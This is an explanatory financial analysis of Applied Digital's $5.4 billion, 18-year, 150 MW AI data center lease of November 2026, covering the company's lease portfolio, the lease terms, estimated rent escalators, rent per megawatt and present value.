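# Applied Digital's $5.4 billion, 150 MW AI data center lease of November 2026

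## Applied Digital and how it leases data centers

On November 23, 2026, the data center developer Applied Digital announced that it had leased 150 megawatts (MW) of capacity, which it still has to build, to a hyperscaler it did not name. A hyperscaler is a company that runs computing on a very large scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. The 18-year lease is worth about $5.4 billion, or about $12.7 billion if the tenant uses every renewal, for a total of 33 years. Applied Digital expects to start handing over the capacity in the first half of 2028, according to International Business Times' *Applied Digital Stock Surges 26% After Landing $5.4 Billion* (2026).

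### From crypto hosting to AI campuses

Applied Digital is based in Dallas and dates from 2021. In its early years it mainly hosted cryptocurrency miners. The miners owned the specialized computers that earn new coins, and Applied Digital housed, powered and maintained the machines. In a May 2026 release, the company's standard description of itself still listed "blockchain" among the workloads it serves, after AI, cloud and networking (Applied Digital, 2026).

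The AI business divides the work the same way. Applied Digital provides a building with electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers, decides what they run and pays rent for the power the building can deliver. AI buildings must meet much stricter requirements than mining halls. A miner loses little when the machines stop for an hour, so a mining hall can be fairly crude. AI computers are packed far more densely and give off so much heat that Applied Digital designs its campuses around liquid cooling. Both businesses need sites with a very large grid connection. The company's first AI campus is in Ellendale, a small town in North Dakota.

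The tenant owns the chips, so it also bears most of the risk that they will be out of date in a few years. Applied Digital bears the risks of a property developer: it may fail to get power to the site, finish on time, borrow cheaply or find a tenant. It starts spending before a tenant has signed. In May 2026 it was marketing more than 1.7 gigawatts (GW, or thousand megawatts) of grid power at new and existing sites. A month earlier, in its release on the Delta Forge 1 campus, Applied Digital (2026) said it expected to open a credit line of up to $300 million, partly for development work on sites that had no lease yet. Once a tenant signs, the company can seek project finance, meaning loans secured on that one project and its rent.

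Wes Cummins, the chief executive, explained the economics on CNBC five days before the November announcement. Scott (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Signs Its Biggest Lease Ever*, quotes him as saying that customers give the company yields "in the low double digits", that it borrows at around 7%, and that "we take the spread in between in locked in contracts". Yield here presumably means a year's income from a building as a share of what the building cost. A $100 million building with an 11% yield would bring in $11 million a year. If Applied Digital had borrowed the whole cost at 7%, it would pay $7 million of that in interest, leaving $4 million to repay the loan and reward shareholders. At an interest rate of 9%, only $2 million would be left.

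### Two ways of counting megawatts

Data center landlords charge by electrical power rather than by floor area, as office landlords do, because power usually runs out before floor space does. The unit in these leases is critical IT load, the power available to the tenant's computers, excluding power used for cooling or lost before reaching them. Utility power is the total a site draws from the grid, so it is always larger.

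Applied Digital designed Polaris Forge 3, the campus in the May release, to deliver 300 MW of critical IT load and gave it about 430 MW of utility power, or about 1.43 MW from the grid for each megawatt the tenant can use. That is well above what cooling alone seems to require. The industry measures overhead by power usage effectiveness, the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computers use. The trade publication Converge Digest gives a projected figure of 1.18 for Polaris Forge 2, another of the company's campuses. At that ratio, 300 MW of computers would need 354 MW in all, about 76 MW less than the Polaris Forge 3 connection provides. Much of the difference is probably headroom, because power usage effectiveness is normally a yearly average, while a grid connection has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year with some capacity in reserve.

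Applied Digital's announcements switch between total campus power and critical IT load. The company describes Delta Forge 1 as a 430 MW campus and has leased 300 MW there. That lease probably takes up the whole campus rather than leaving 130 MW free, because Polaris Forge 3 has exactly the same proportions. The 150 MW in the November lease is critical IT load, so the site will need a grid connection larger than 150 MW.

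### What the tenant signs

The base term is the period the tenant commits to at the start. At Polaris Forge 3 it is about 15 years, with rent of about $7.5 billion. The tenant then has options to renew but no obligation to do so. If it uses all of them, the lease grows to about $18.2 billion. Applied Digital gives both figures in its announcements, and warns investors in the cautionary text at the end that it will recognize no further revenue from a customer who does not renew. The base-term figure is therefore better for comparing leases. The larger figure depends on the tenant still wanting a building designed for the computers of 2027 long after those computers are gone, though the grid connection alone might be reason enough to stay.

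During the base term, leases are usually take-or-pay, meaning the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the capacity. Applied Digital describes the Polaris Forge 3 lease as take-or-pay, and Scott reports the same structure for its leases with CoreWeave, a younger company that rents out AI computing and was Applied Digital's first large AI tenant.

The value of such a promise depends on whether the tenant can still keep it in year 14. Every recent Applied Digital announcement therefore emphasizes investment-grade tenants, which are those rated BBB- or higher by S&P or Fitch, or Baa3 or higher by Moody's. Such a rating signals a low risk of default, and it matters as much to Applied Digital's lenders as to its shareholders because the rent repays the loans. CoreWeave is not investment grade, but Applied Digital seems to count it as a hyperscaler, since the company said in April 2026 that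 it had three hyperscale tenants, two of them investment grade.

Contracted revenue, the figure that headlines about the company usually quote, is the total rent due over the base terms of all signed leases. It is not discounted for time, so a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due next month, and it does not subtract construction costs or loan interest. Citing the company's quarterly filing of October 7, Prior (2026) reports in *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio* that tenants then owed at least $35.7 billion under their leases, of which $26.6 billion is due only after May 2031.

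### The leases so far

Applied Digital built up this portfolio in about a year and a half. CoreWeave was the first tenant, leasing 400 MW at Polaris Forge 1 in Ellendale during 2025, the last 150 MW under a separate lease. In October 2025 an unnamed investment-grade hyperscaler ("hyperscaler A" in the table below) leased 200 MW at Polaris Forge 2, near Harwood, North Dakota. That tenant also obtained a right of first refusal over another 800 MW, according to the company release that Fierce Network republished as *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler*. This right lets the tenant lease the extra capacity before anyone else if Applied Digital wants to lease it out, but it adds nothing to contracted revenue until the tenant uses it.

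Starting in April 2026, a different investment-grade company, "hyperscaler B", signed three leases in three months: Delta Forge 1 in Louisiana, Polaris Forge 3, which Applied Digital places only in "a northern state", and Delta Forge 2. PTC, a telecommunications industry association, published a summary of the Delta Forge 2 announcement that confirms all three have the same tenant.

| Date | Campus | Tenant | Critical IT load | Base term | Base-term value |
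|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Polaris Forge 1 | CoreWeave | 400 MW | about 15 years | about $11 billion |
| October 2025 | Polaris Forge 2 | Hyperscaler A | 200 MW | about 15 years | $5.0 billion |
| April 2026 | Delta Forge 1 | Hyperscaler B | 300 MW | about 15 years | $7.5 billion |
| May 2026 | Polaris Forge 3 | Hyperscaler B | 300 MW | about 15 years | $7.5 billion |
| June 2026 | Delta Forge 2 | Hyperscaler B | 210 MW | 15 years | $5.2 billion |
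| November 2026 | Not confirmed | Unnamed, investment grade | 150 MW | 18 years | $5.4 billion |
| **Total** | | | **1,560 MW** | | **about $41.6 billion** |

The $11 billion in the CoreWeave row is the $31 billion total that Applied Digital gave in May 2026 minus the value of its other three leases at that date.

The five rows before November total 1,410 MW, which matches Prior's figure, and $36.2 billion, which is consistent with the "approximately $36 billion" in PTC's summary. The November lease raises the dollar total to about $41.6 billion, consistent with the company's own figure of "above $41 billion". International Business Times reports that Applied Digital now has more than 1.6 GW under contract, but the leases total 1.56 GW. The simplest explanation is that the 1.6 GW figure was rounded up, though that would not justify "more than".

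Applied Digital also publishes the share of contracted revenue that comes from investment-grade tenants, which allows a second check on the table. The table's figures give a share of 53% after the April lease, 65% after May and 74% after November, while the company reported "more than 50%", "approximately 65%" and about 75%. The inferred $11 billion for CoreWeave must therefore be roughly right. Applied Digital has also quickly become less dependent on CoreWeave, its first AI tenant. Every lease since October 2025 has gone to an investment-grade company, and CoreWeave's share of contracted revenue has dropped to roughly a quarter.

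The campus in the November row is uncertain. Scott places the new lease at Polaris Forge 1, which he describes as a 400 MW campus with CoreWeave as its only tenant. It is very unlikely that both claims are true, because CoreWeave's leases already account for 400 MW there. Scott may have confused the new lease with CoreWeave's 150 MW lease at Polaris Forge 1. The International Business Times report of the announcement does not name a campus.

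The November lease ranks fourth by value in the table, behind CoreWeave's commitments and the leases at Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3, and is the smallest entry by capacity, although the headline of Scott's article called it the company's "Biggest Lease Ever". With renewals, it could reach $12.7 billion, the same as Delta Forge 2 and well below the $18.2 billion possible at Polaris Forge 3. It is three years longer than any earlier lease, and Scott puts its rent per megawatt about 20% above that of the company's previous hyperscaler deals.

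Most of this capacity is not yet earning rent. Prior reports that Applied Digital operates 250 MW, all of it at Polaris Forge 1, which is about 16% of what it has now leased. Scott puts base rent in the latest quarter at $65.8 million. Polaris Forge 2 was due to open in phases from 2026, followed by Delta Forge 1 in mid-2027 and Polaris Forge 3 in August 2027. Delta Forge 2 and the November lease both have a target of the first half of 2028, so the company plans to be delivering 360 MW under the two leases at around the same time.

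## What the lease commits each side to

The only public terms of the November lease are its capacity, base term, renewals, value and target delivery date. *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW* (Faisal, 2026) reports all five, and *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder* (Stenlund, 2026), from the Swedish business site Realtid, confirms the capacity, base term and base value. Some of these terms bind both companies, but the renewals are the tenant's choice, and the delivery date depends partly on utilities and regulators.

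### The capacity and the base term

Applied Digital has to supply 150 MW of power to the tenant's computers. That is roughly the capacity of one building of the company's repeatable design, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for the year to May 31, 2026. Delta Forge 1 has two such buildings, totaling 300 MW, under two leases, according to Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model*. If the November lease covers a single building, a serious problem there would delay the whole contract, whereas at Delta Forge 1 one building could earn rent while the other was delayed.

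The tenant commits to the space for the 18-year base term, and during that time Applied Digital can't lease it to anyone else, even at a higher price. The term of a lease on an unbuilt data center normally begins when the landlord hands over the capacity. If that is the case here, the base term would end in about 2046 and the last renewal in about 2061.

The $5.4 billion is the rent for 18 years, an average of $300 million a year. If the lease is take-or-pay, the tenant must pay that rent whether or not it uses the data center.

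The May lease at Polaris Forge 3 is take-or-pay, and Asianet Newsable describes the June lease at Delta Forge 2 the same way. The annual report describes every lease in the portfolio at that time as take-or-pay and "non-cancellable". A tenant that ends a lease by choice, rather than because the landlord broke the agreement, must pay the full remaining value of the contract.

The November lease is probably take-or-pay, because every earlier one was and Applied Digital needs dependable rent to borrow against. This is an inference, since the annual report predates the lease and Faisal does not mention take-or-pay.

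Faisal writes that the outcome depends partly on whether the tenant will still want 150 MW when the building opens in 2028. Under a non-cancellable take-or-pay lease, a tenant that lost interest in 2029 would still owe rent until 2046. Under a weaker contract, the $5.4 billion itself would depend partly on whether the tenant still wanted the capacity.

### The renewals

At the end of the base term, the tenant can renew or leave, and Applied Digital must accept either decision. The lease is worth $12.7 billion only if it runs the full 33 years, so $7.3 billion of that, or 57%, depends on the tenant renewing. Applied Digital warns that if a tenant does not renew, "we will not recognize further revenue from such customer under its respective lease".

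In its July 2026 results, Applied Digital (2026) put the total value of its leases at about $36 billion. That total would rise to about $86 billion if tenants used every renewal, but they had not committed to do so.

The 15 optional years in the November lease are probably three five-year renewal options. Applied Digital reports that arrangement at four of its five campuses; the fifth, Polaris Forge 2, has two options. If the new lease follows the pattern, the tenant could leave after 18, 23, 28 or 33 years. If it renewed only once, the lease's final value would fall between the two published figures.

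The renewal years would bring in an average of about $487 million each, against $300 million in the base term, presumably because the rent keeps rising. Applied Digital's ability to put a dollar figure on them suggests that the lease already sets the rent for those years, or at least a formula for it. This favors the tenant, because Applied Digital would gain little if market rents rose during the renewal years and could lose a lot if they fell. The tenant can renew at the agreed rent if similar buildings rent for more in 2046, and can leave, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate, if they rent for less. It may well stay, since moving that many computers is expensive and requires another site with power.

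The $12.7 billion total is also easy to attribute to the wrong lease, because the June lease at Delta Forge 2 has the same total and a similar base value and delivery date.

| | Delta Forge 2, June 2026 | New lease, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT load | 210 MW | 150 MW |
| Base term | 15 years | 18 years |
| Base-term value | $5.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Maximum term | 30 years | 33 years |
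| Value with all renewals | $12.7 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Optional part | $7.5 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Start of delivery | First half of 2028 | First half of 2028 |
| Take-or-pay | Yes | Not confirmed |

The November tenant would pay about as much for 150 MW over 33 years as the June tenant would for 210 MW over 30 years. The totals match by coincidence, because of rounding and the lengths of the contracts.

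### The conditions on delivery

Faisal reports that Applied Digital aims to start delivery in the first half of 2028, depending on progress in developing the site, agreements with utilities and regulatory approval. The company has a fair amount of control over its own building work, but the utility that must connect the site and the public authorities that must grant permits don't have to follow the lease's timetable. The risks listed at the front of the annual report include "delays or denials of entitlements or permits", covering zoning, siting and utility permits.

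The 2028 delivery date is best read as a forecast. In the annual report, Applied Digital describes the delivery dates for its earlier leases as management's current estimates, subject to construction, permitting and grid connection. The November contract almost certainly sets its own deadlines, which may be later than the 2028 target. The tenant's right to claim compensation or leave would depend on those deadlines, so Applied Digital could miss the target without breaching the lease.

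The November tenant may receive its 150 MW in stages after delivery begins, in which case the rent would probably rise in stages too. Polaris Forge 3 is due to open in August 2027, but the annual report shows delivery there continuing into the second half of 2028. One building at Polaris Forge 1 was only partly operational when Applied Digital wrote that report.

If the lease is take-or-pay, the tenant bears most of the risk of delay once Applied Digital hands over capacity. A hyperscaler whose chips arrived six months late would still owe rent for the months it couldn't use the building.

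### How the lease could end early

Under Applied Digital's earlier leases, a tenant that leaves early by choice must pay the remaining rent. If the November lease has the same clause and the rent is flat, a tenant leaving after nine years would owe the remaining $2.7 billion, or more if the rent rises each year. Leaving would save it nothing, so it would do better to keep the building or, if the lease allows, sublet it. If it left anyway, Applied Digital would have both the money and a building to lease again.

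The clause Applied Digital describes covers only termination for convenience. A tenant that leaves because the landlord has failed to deliver is in a much stronger position, since leases for unbuilt data centers commonly set a final deadline after which the tenant may leave without owing future rent. Simply Wall St's *Applied Digital Faces CoreWeave Dependence And Contract Risks For Future Revenue* names lease termination clauses as a key risk to the company's contracted revenue and advises investors to watch "construction milestones tied to lease terms". That warning concerns the company as a whole, and CoreWeave in particular. Neither the article nor the annual report's description of the earlier leases establishes what the November contract contains.

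It would be much worse for Applied Digital if the tenant left over a missed deadline than if the tenant chose to leave in year nine. The company would have spent most of the construction money and have loans to repay, with no rent and probably no termination payment. It might also owe the tenant compensation.

Applied Digital would then have to find another tenant for 150 MW. Few companies need that much capacity in one place, and Applied Digital's AI campuses together have only a handful of tenants. The annual report lists dependence on principal customers among the company's main risks. It also names more than a dozen competitors that could be offering space at the same time, several of them former crypto hosts such as IREN and TeraWulf. The building should be easier to lease again than one made to a single tenant's specifications, because it uses a standard design that Applied Digital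 says major hyperscalers have already qualified.

A tenant with a right to leave over a delay would also probably use it at a bad time for Applied Digital. When data center capacity is scarce, the tenant has good reason to wait because it would struggle to find an alternative. It is more likely to leave when capacity is plentiful and rents are falling, which is when Applied Digital would find it hardest to replace the lost rent.

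### The terms that remain unpublished

Applied Digital also filed an investor presentation with the US Securities and Exchange Commission the week of the announcement. Basis Desk's *Applied Digital Files SEC Update on 150 MW AI Factories* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions the standard 150 MW design and construction times but none of the new lease's terms. Several of the missing terms could change what the $5.4 billion is worth to Applied Digital.

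The rent escalator is the fixed percentage by which the rent rises each year. The steeper it is, the less of the $5.4 billion arrives in the early years, when the construction loans are largest.

It is also unclear who pays for electricity and operations. In many large data center leases, the tenant pays for power, and often for maintenance, insurance and property tax, on top of the rent. That leaves most of the rent to repay loans and reward shareholders. Running 150 MW of computers around the clock uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $66 million at an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than a fifth of the average annual rent, before any cooling. If Applied Digital had to pay for power out of the rent, it would bear this cost and be exposed to changes in electricity prices for 18 years.

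Data center landlords usually promise a level of reliability and reduce the rent when they fall short of it. Take-or-pay would not protect Applied Digital from such reductions, because it applies only when the tenant does not use power that the landlord has made available. The company's operating risk depends on how large any reductions would be and whether repeated failures would let the tenant leave.

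Penalties for late delivery matter sooner. Each month of delay would postpone about $25 million of rent at the average rate, or somewhat less at the lower rent of the first years. Applied Digital would also owe any penalty while the building was earning nothing. The contract may excuse delays caused by a utility or a regulator, which is plausible given the conditions attached to the 2028 date. If it doesn't, Applied Digital would owe penalties for delays that other organizations caused.

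A guarantee can make a parent company liable for a lease its subsidiary signed. Applied Digital signed its CoreWeave leases through subsidiaries set up for individual buildings, and the parent company guaranteed their obligations, according to the annual report. A tenant can also hold a lease through a subsidiary. In March 2026, CoreWeave transferred one of its leases to a wholly owned subsidiary in an internal reorganization. If a subsidiary of the November tenant signed the lease, or can take it over later, the parent's investment-grade rating protects Applied Digital only to the extent that the parent has guaranteed the rent.

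The tenant may also have rights to expand, like the right of first refusal that Fierce Network reported at Polaris Forge 2. Such a right could lead to a much larger contract on the same site. It could also make the remaining capacity harder to lease to other companies, which may hesitate to spend months negotiating for space that the existing tenant can claim at the end.

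## What $5.4 billion means per megawatt, per year and today

The lease's rent averages $300 million a year. Divided by 150 MW, that is $2.0 million a year per megawatt of critical IT load, the figure Scott gives. Rent per megawatt makes leases of different sizes comparable.

The table below shows each lease's base-term value per megawatt-year (one megawatt leased for one year). The values for the earlier leases come from Applied Digital's annual report.

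| Lease | Signed | Base-term value | Megawatt-years | Average rent per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Polaris Forge 1 | 2025 | $11.0 billion | 6,000 | $1.83 million |
| Polaris Forge 2 | October 2025 | $5.0 billion | 3,000 | $1.67 million |
| Delta Forge 1 | April 2026 | $7.5 billion | 4,500 | $1.67 million |
| Polaris Forge 3 | May 2026 | $7.5 billion | 4,500 | $1.67 million |
| Delta Forge 2 | June 2026 | $5.2 billion | 3,150 | $1.65 million |
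| New lease | November 2026 | $5.4 billion | 2,700 | $2.00 million |

Rent hardly changed across the four leases that investment-grade tenants signed between October 2025 and June 2026. The rent in the November lease is 20% above their average, which matches the premium Scott reports. Applied Digital rounds its lease values to the nearest $100 million, so the true premium could be from 18% to 22%.

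CoreWeave, the tenant with the weakest credit, pays more than the earlier hyperscalers, and one of its leases seems to match the November rent. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2025), which announced the first two CoreWeave leases, values them at about $3 billion for 100 MW and $4 billion for 150 MW, both over about 15 years. That would be $2.0 million per megawatt a year in the smaller building and $1.78 million in the larger.

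The difference is probably due to rounding. In Applied Digital's *Leases*, a note to its 2025 accounts, the minimum rent on the two buildings adds up to $6.76 billion, not $7 billion. That is an average of $1.80 million per megawatt a year. If both buildings were leased at that rate, the leases would be worth $2.7 billion and $4.1 billion, which round to $3 billion and $4 billion. The November lease therefore probably has the highest average rent per megawatt in the portfolio, though it is only about 10% above what CoreWeave agreed to pay in 2025.

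### How fast the rent rises

Applied Digital hasn't published the lease's rent escalator, but its two published totals are enough to estimate one, assuming rent grows at the same rate every year through the base term and all renewals.

Suppose the first year's rent is R and the rent grows by a fraction g each year. The total over n years is then R × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g. Dividing the 33-year total by the 18-year total removes R, leaving one equation with one unknown:

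((1 + g)^33 − 1) / ((1 + g)^18 − 1) = 12.7 / 5.4 = 2.352

The left side is 2.25 when g is 2.5%, 2.35 when it is 3% and 2.46 when it is 3.5%. The solution is almost exactly 3%.

If rent grows 3% a year, the 18-year total is 23.4 times the first year's rent. The first year's rent would therefore be $5.4 billion divided by 23.4, or about $231 million, which is $1.54 million per megawatt. Rent would stay below the $300 million average for the first nine years and reach about $381 million in year 18.

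The calculation is easier for the May and June leases, because using every renewal doubles their length from 15 years to 30. If rent grows at a steady annual rate g, each optional year costs (1 + g)^15 times as much as the base-term year 15 years earlier, so the optional rent divided by the base rent equals (1 + g)^15. According to the June release by Applied Digital (2026), the Delta Forge 2 lease is worth $5.2 billion over the base term and $12.7 billion in total. The optional part is therefore $7.5 billion, the ratio is 1.44, and g is about 2.5%. At Polaris Forge 3, the optional rent is $10.7 billion and the base rent is $7.5 billion, so the ratio is 1.43 and g is about 2.4%.

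| | Polaris Forge 3 | Delta Forge 2 | New lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated escalator | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Range allowed by rounding | 2.3% to 2.5% | 2.3% to 2.6% | 2.9% to 3.1% |
| First-year rent | $421 million | $291 million | $231 million |
| First-year rent per MW | $1.40 million | $1.38 million | $1.54 million |

The ranges assume that Applied Digital rounded every total to the nearest $100 million. The new lease's first-year rent could therefore be anywhere from $226 million to $236 million, or $1.50 million to $1.57 million per megawatt. Rounding can't explain why the new lease's escalator differs from the other two, because the ranges don't overlap.

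The CoreWeave leases give some support to the 3% figure. According to the 2025 lease note, minimum rent on the first two buildings is $372.1 million in the year to May 2028, $383.3 million the next year and $394.8 million the year after, an increase of 3.0% each time. The method also gives about the right rent for these leases. A 15-year lease totaling $6.76 billion with a 3% escalator would start at about $1.45 million per megawatt and reach $1.50 million in its second year. The note's figure for the year to May 2028, when both buildings should be fully open, is $1.49 million.

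The assumption that the renewals continue the same pattern may not hold. Many commercial leases reset the rent at renewal, either to the market rate or to a figure agreed at the start. If the November lease had a 2% escalator and a higher starting point for the renewals, the first year's rent would be about $252 million, or $1.68 million per megawatt, and the rent would jump by about 20% in year 19. With no escalator, the tenant would pay $300 million a year during the initial term and an average of 62% more per year during the renewals. All of these patterns produce the same two published totals.

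### What the payment schedule suggests

The schedule of rent due under the earlier leases doesn't fit the estimates well. According to Prior, the October quarterly filing showed $468 million due in the rest of the fiscal year to May 2027, $1.58 billion the following year and $2.36 billion the year after that. The total is $35.7 billion, with $26.6 billion due after May 2031, so about $4.7 billion is left for the two years to May 2031. All 1,410 MW should be open by then, so tenants would be paying about $2.35 billion a year, or $1.66 million per megawatt.

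That is too high for leases whose rent starts low and climbs. If rent grew about 2.5% a year on the hyperscaler leases and 3% on the CoreWeave leases, tenants would owe only about $4.25 billion over those two years, or $1.51 million per megawatt. Rounding in the published figures can explain only about $0.1 billion of the $0.4 billion difference.

The schedule fits much better if rent is flat during the base term of the four hyperscaler leases and only CoreWeave's rent rises. Total rent for the two years would then be about $4.6 billion. The larger sums for the renewal years at Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2 would come from a jump of about 43% or 44% when the base term ends, not from yearly increases. Other explanations are possible, such as extra payments early in a lease, and the test depends on Prior having copied the filing's figures correctly.

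None of this shows how the November lease works, since the filing came out before Applied Digital announced it. The 3% estimate is still plausible, partly because it is so close to a round number that landlords commonly use and Applied Digital has used before. But the first year's rent is better given as a range from about $231 million with a 3% escalator to $300 million with level rent.

The difference will be hard to see in Applied Digital's reported revenue. US accounting rules generally require a landlord to spread fixed rent increases evenly over the term of an operating lease, the usual kind for a building. Applied Digital would therefore report about $300 million of rent in the first full year even if it collected only $231 million. The $69 million gap would matter to lenders because the company needs cash to pay interest.

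### How large the premium really is

The 20% premium compares an 18-year average with 15-year averages. If rent rises every year, a longer lease has a higher average even when the rent is the same in the years both leases cover. Years 16 to 18 would be the most expensive of the November lease, and the older leases' base terms don't include them.

Without those three years, the tenant would pay an average of $1.91 million per megawatt per year over the first 15 years, assuming a 3% annual escalator. That is about 15% more than in the May and June leases. The rent would be about 10% higher in the first year, and the gap would then grow because the new lease's rent rises faster.

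| Measure, assuming steadily rising rent | Polaris Forge 3 | Delta Forge 2 | New lease | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole base term, per MW | $1.67 million | $1.65 million | $2.00 million | 20% to 21% |
| Average over the first 15 years, per MW | $1.67 million | $1.65 million | $1.91 million | 14% to 15% |
| First-year rent per MW | $1.40 million | $1.38 million | $1.54 million | 9% to 11% |
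| Value of the first 15 years at an 8% discount rate, per MW | $13.8 million | $13.6 million | $15.6 million | 13% to 15% |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison, because it covers the same number of years in each lease and gives less weight to later rent. The premium in that row is about 14%.

If all three leases have level rent, the November tenant pays about 20% more from the first year. The comparison would look worse for Applied Digital if the earlier leases are level, as the payment schedule suggests, and the new one rises by 3% a year. The November tenant would then start out paying 7% or 8% less per megawatt than the earlier hyperscalers and overtake them in the fourth year.

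The premium over CoreWeave's rent is smaller but perhaps more informative. CoreWeave's first two leases run for about 15 years with a 3% escalator. If the November lease had the same terms, its rent would be about 6% higher than CoreWeave's, both in the first year and on average. Landlords normally charge weaker tenants more to cover the risk that they stop paying, so an investment-grade company agreeing to pay more than CoreWeave did in 2025 would suggest that rents for this kind of space have risen.

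### Costs and incentives behind the rent

The headline rent also leaves out anything Applied Digital gave the tenant in return for signing. With the first two CoreWeave leases, it issued a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The 2025 Form 8-K says CoreWeave could buy about 13.1 million shares at $7.19 each. Applied Digital issued another warrant with CoreWeave's third lease, and the annual report values that warrant at $121.2 million and treats it as a lease incentive.

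For a 150 MW building, the warrant's $121.2 million value is about $0.8 million per megawatt, or a little under half of an average year's rent. It is only about 3% of the roughly $4 billion due under the third lease, but CoreWeave gets the warrant at the start and pays the rent over 15 years. If the rent is discounted at 8% a year to account for that delay, the warrant was worth between 5% and 6% of the rent and lowered CoreWeave's effective rent by about that much.

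The published terms of the November lease don't mention a warrant. If there isn't one, the gap between the November rent and CoreWeave's is wider than it looks from the headline figures, perhaps 10% or more on matching terms. If there is one, the tenant may be getting back some of the premium over the earlier hyperscaler leases as shares.

Operating costs could make a bigger difference. The 2025 lease note excludes "reimbursements of operating expenses" from CoreWeave's minimum rent, so CoreWeave pays the rent plus at least some of the cost of running the buildings. This is close to what property companies call a triple-net lease.

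The November premium is about $0.34 million per megawatt a year, or roughly $50 million a year for the whole building. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the tenant's computers would cost about $0.44 million per megawatt a year. If the November rent included power and the earlier rents did not, Applied Digital would keep only about $1.56 million per megawatt a year, less than the earlier hyperscalers pay on average. The rent is unlikely to include power, because few landlords would promise to supply that much electricity at a fixed price for 18 years. It is more likely to include smaller items such as maintenance or security staff, which could account for part of the premium.

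The average of $2.0 million per megawatt also doesn't account for times when the building falls short of the agreed level of service. Under the CoreWeave leases, Applied Digital may owe the tenant credits when that happens.

### What the rent is worth today

Contracted revenue adds up all the payments without discounting the later ones. Investors would pay much less now for a dollar due in 2045 than for one due in 2028, because they could invest the earlier dollar in the meantime and the later one is less certain to arrive. Present value accounts for this by reducing each payment at a yearly discount rate for the time until it is due. At 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 now.

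For rent that grows at a steady rate, the present value at the start of the lease comes from the growing-annuity formula, in which R is the first year's rent, g the escalator, r the discount rate and n the number of years:

Present value = R / (r − g) × (1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^n)

With R at $231 million, g at 3%, r at 8% and n at 18, the first part of the formula is about $4.61 billion, which would be the value of the rent if it kept growing forever. Multiplying by the second part, 0.574, removes the value of rent after year 18 and leaves $2.65 billion, slightly less than half of the headline $5.4 billion.

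The lease doesn't start until 2028, so the value in November 2026 is even lower. The next table assumes that the whole 150 MW opens in May 2028, a year and a half after the announcement, and that the tenant pays at the end of each year.

| Discount rate | 3% escalator, at start of lease | 3% escalator, in November 2026 | Level rent, at start of lease | Level rent, in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
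| 7% | $2.86 billion | $2.59 billion | $3.02 billion | $2.73 billion |
| 8% | $2.65 billion | $2.36 billion | $2.81 billion | $2.51 billion |
| 10% | $2.29 billion | $1.98 billion | $2.46 billion | $2.13 billion |

The committed rent was worth between $2.0 billion and $2.7 billion when Applied Digital announced the lease. Monthly payments, which are more common, would raise these values by 3% to 5%, and a gradual opening would lower them. A six-month delay would reduce the value by about $90 million at an 8% discount rate with a 3% escalator, even if the tenant still paid for a full 18 years and Applied Digital owed no penalty.

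The discount rate matters more than the escalator. Once the building is open, the rent is a promise from an investment-grade company, so a rate below 7% might be reasonable. Before then, the rent depends on Applied Digital finishing the building. According to the Form 8-K, if Applied Digital misses a specified delivery date under either of the first two CoreWeave leases, CoreWeave can, with limited exceptions, end that lease and owe nothing more. A higher rate makes sense for as long as the November tenant may have a similar right.

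In its May 2025 accounts, Applied Digital discounted what it owed on the offices and equipment it rents at 9.4% to 9.7%. Those rates reflect Applied Digital's own borrowing costs, not its tenants' reliability, so they are probably too high for discounting a hyperscaler's rent on a finished building. The company has borrowed more recently at around 7%.

Discounting also makes the renewals much less important, because the first renewal payment would come almost two decades after the lease starts. The renewals raise the headline value by 135%, from $5.4 billion to $12.7 billion. Discounted at 8%, the optional $7.3 billion would add only about $1.0 billion, or 38%, to the value at the start of the lease. At 10%, it would add about $630 million. Both figures assume the tenant is certain to stay for all 33 years. It isn't, so the renewals are worth less than that to Applied Digital.

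The same method reduces the value of the company's older leases by less, because some of them already produce rent. At a discount rate of 8%, the $35.7 billion was worth roughly $20 billion in the fall of 2026, or about 56% of the headline amount, compared with 44% to 46% for the November lease. This estimate uses Prior's schedule and assumes that tenants pay the $26.6 billion due after May 2031 evenly over about 11 years.

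These values, like contracted revenue, exclude construction costs, interest and any running costs the tenant doesn't cover. A lease with a present value of $2.4 billion could still lose money if the building cost too much.

### Other developers' leases and the direction of rents

Applied Digital competes for tenants with other companies that moved into AI from cryptocurrency, including Hut 8, Cipher, TeraWulf and Galaxy. Their headline lease values also need to be converted to rent per megawatt per year before they can be compared with the $2.0 million average. Lease length alone can make a large difference to that figure. The table below shows the average rent for leases of different lengths, all with a starting rent of $1.54 million per megawatt and a 3% escalator.

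| Length of base term | Average rent per MW per year |
|---|---|
| 10 years | $1.76 million |
| 15 years | $1.91 million |
| 18 years | $2.00 million |
| 25 years | $2.24 million |

A developer with a 25-year lease could therefore report an average annual rent 27% higher than one with a 10-year lease, even though both tenants would pay the same rent in each of the first 10 years. The first-year rent and the escalator are much better for comparing leases, when a developer publishes them.

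Which megawatts are counted matters just as much. At Polaris Forge 3, Applied Digital has 1.43 MW of utility power for each megawatt of critical IT load. If the November site has the same ratio, its annual rent is $2.0 million per megawatt of critical IT load but only $1.4 million per megawatt of utility power. Comparing one developer's rent per megawatt of critical IT load with another's per megawatt of total grid connection would make rents for identical buildings appear to differ by more than 40%. Whether the tenant or the landlord pays the operating costs can shift the comparison by another few hundred thousand dollars per megawatt a year.

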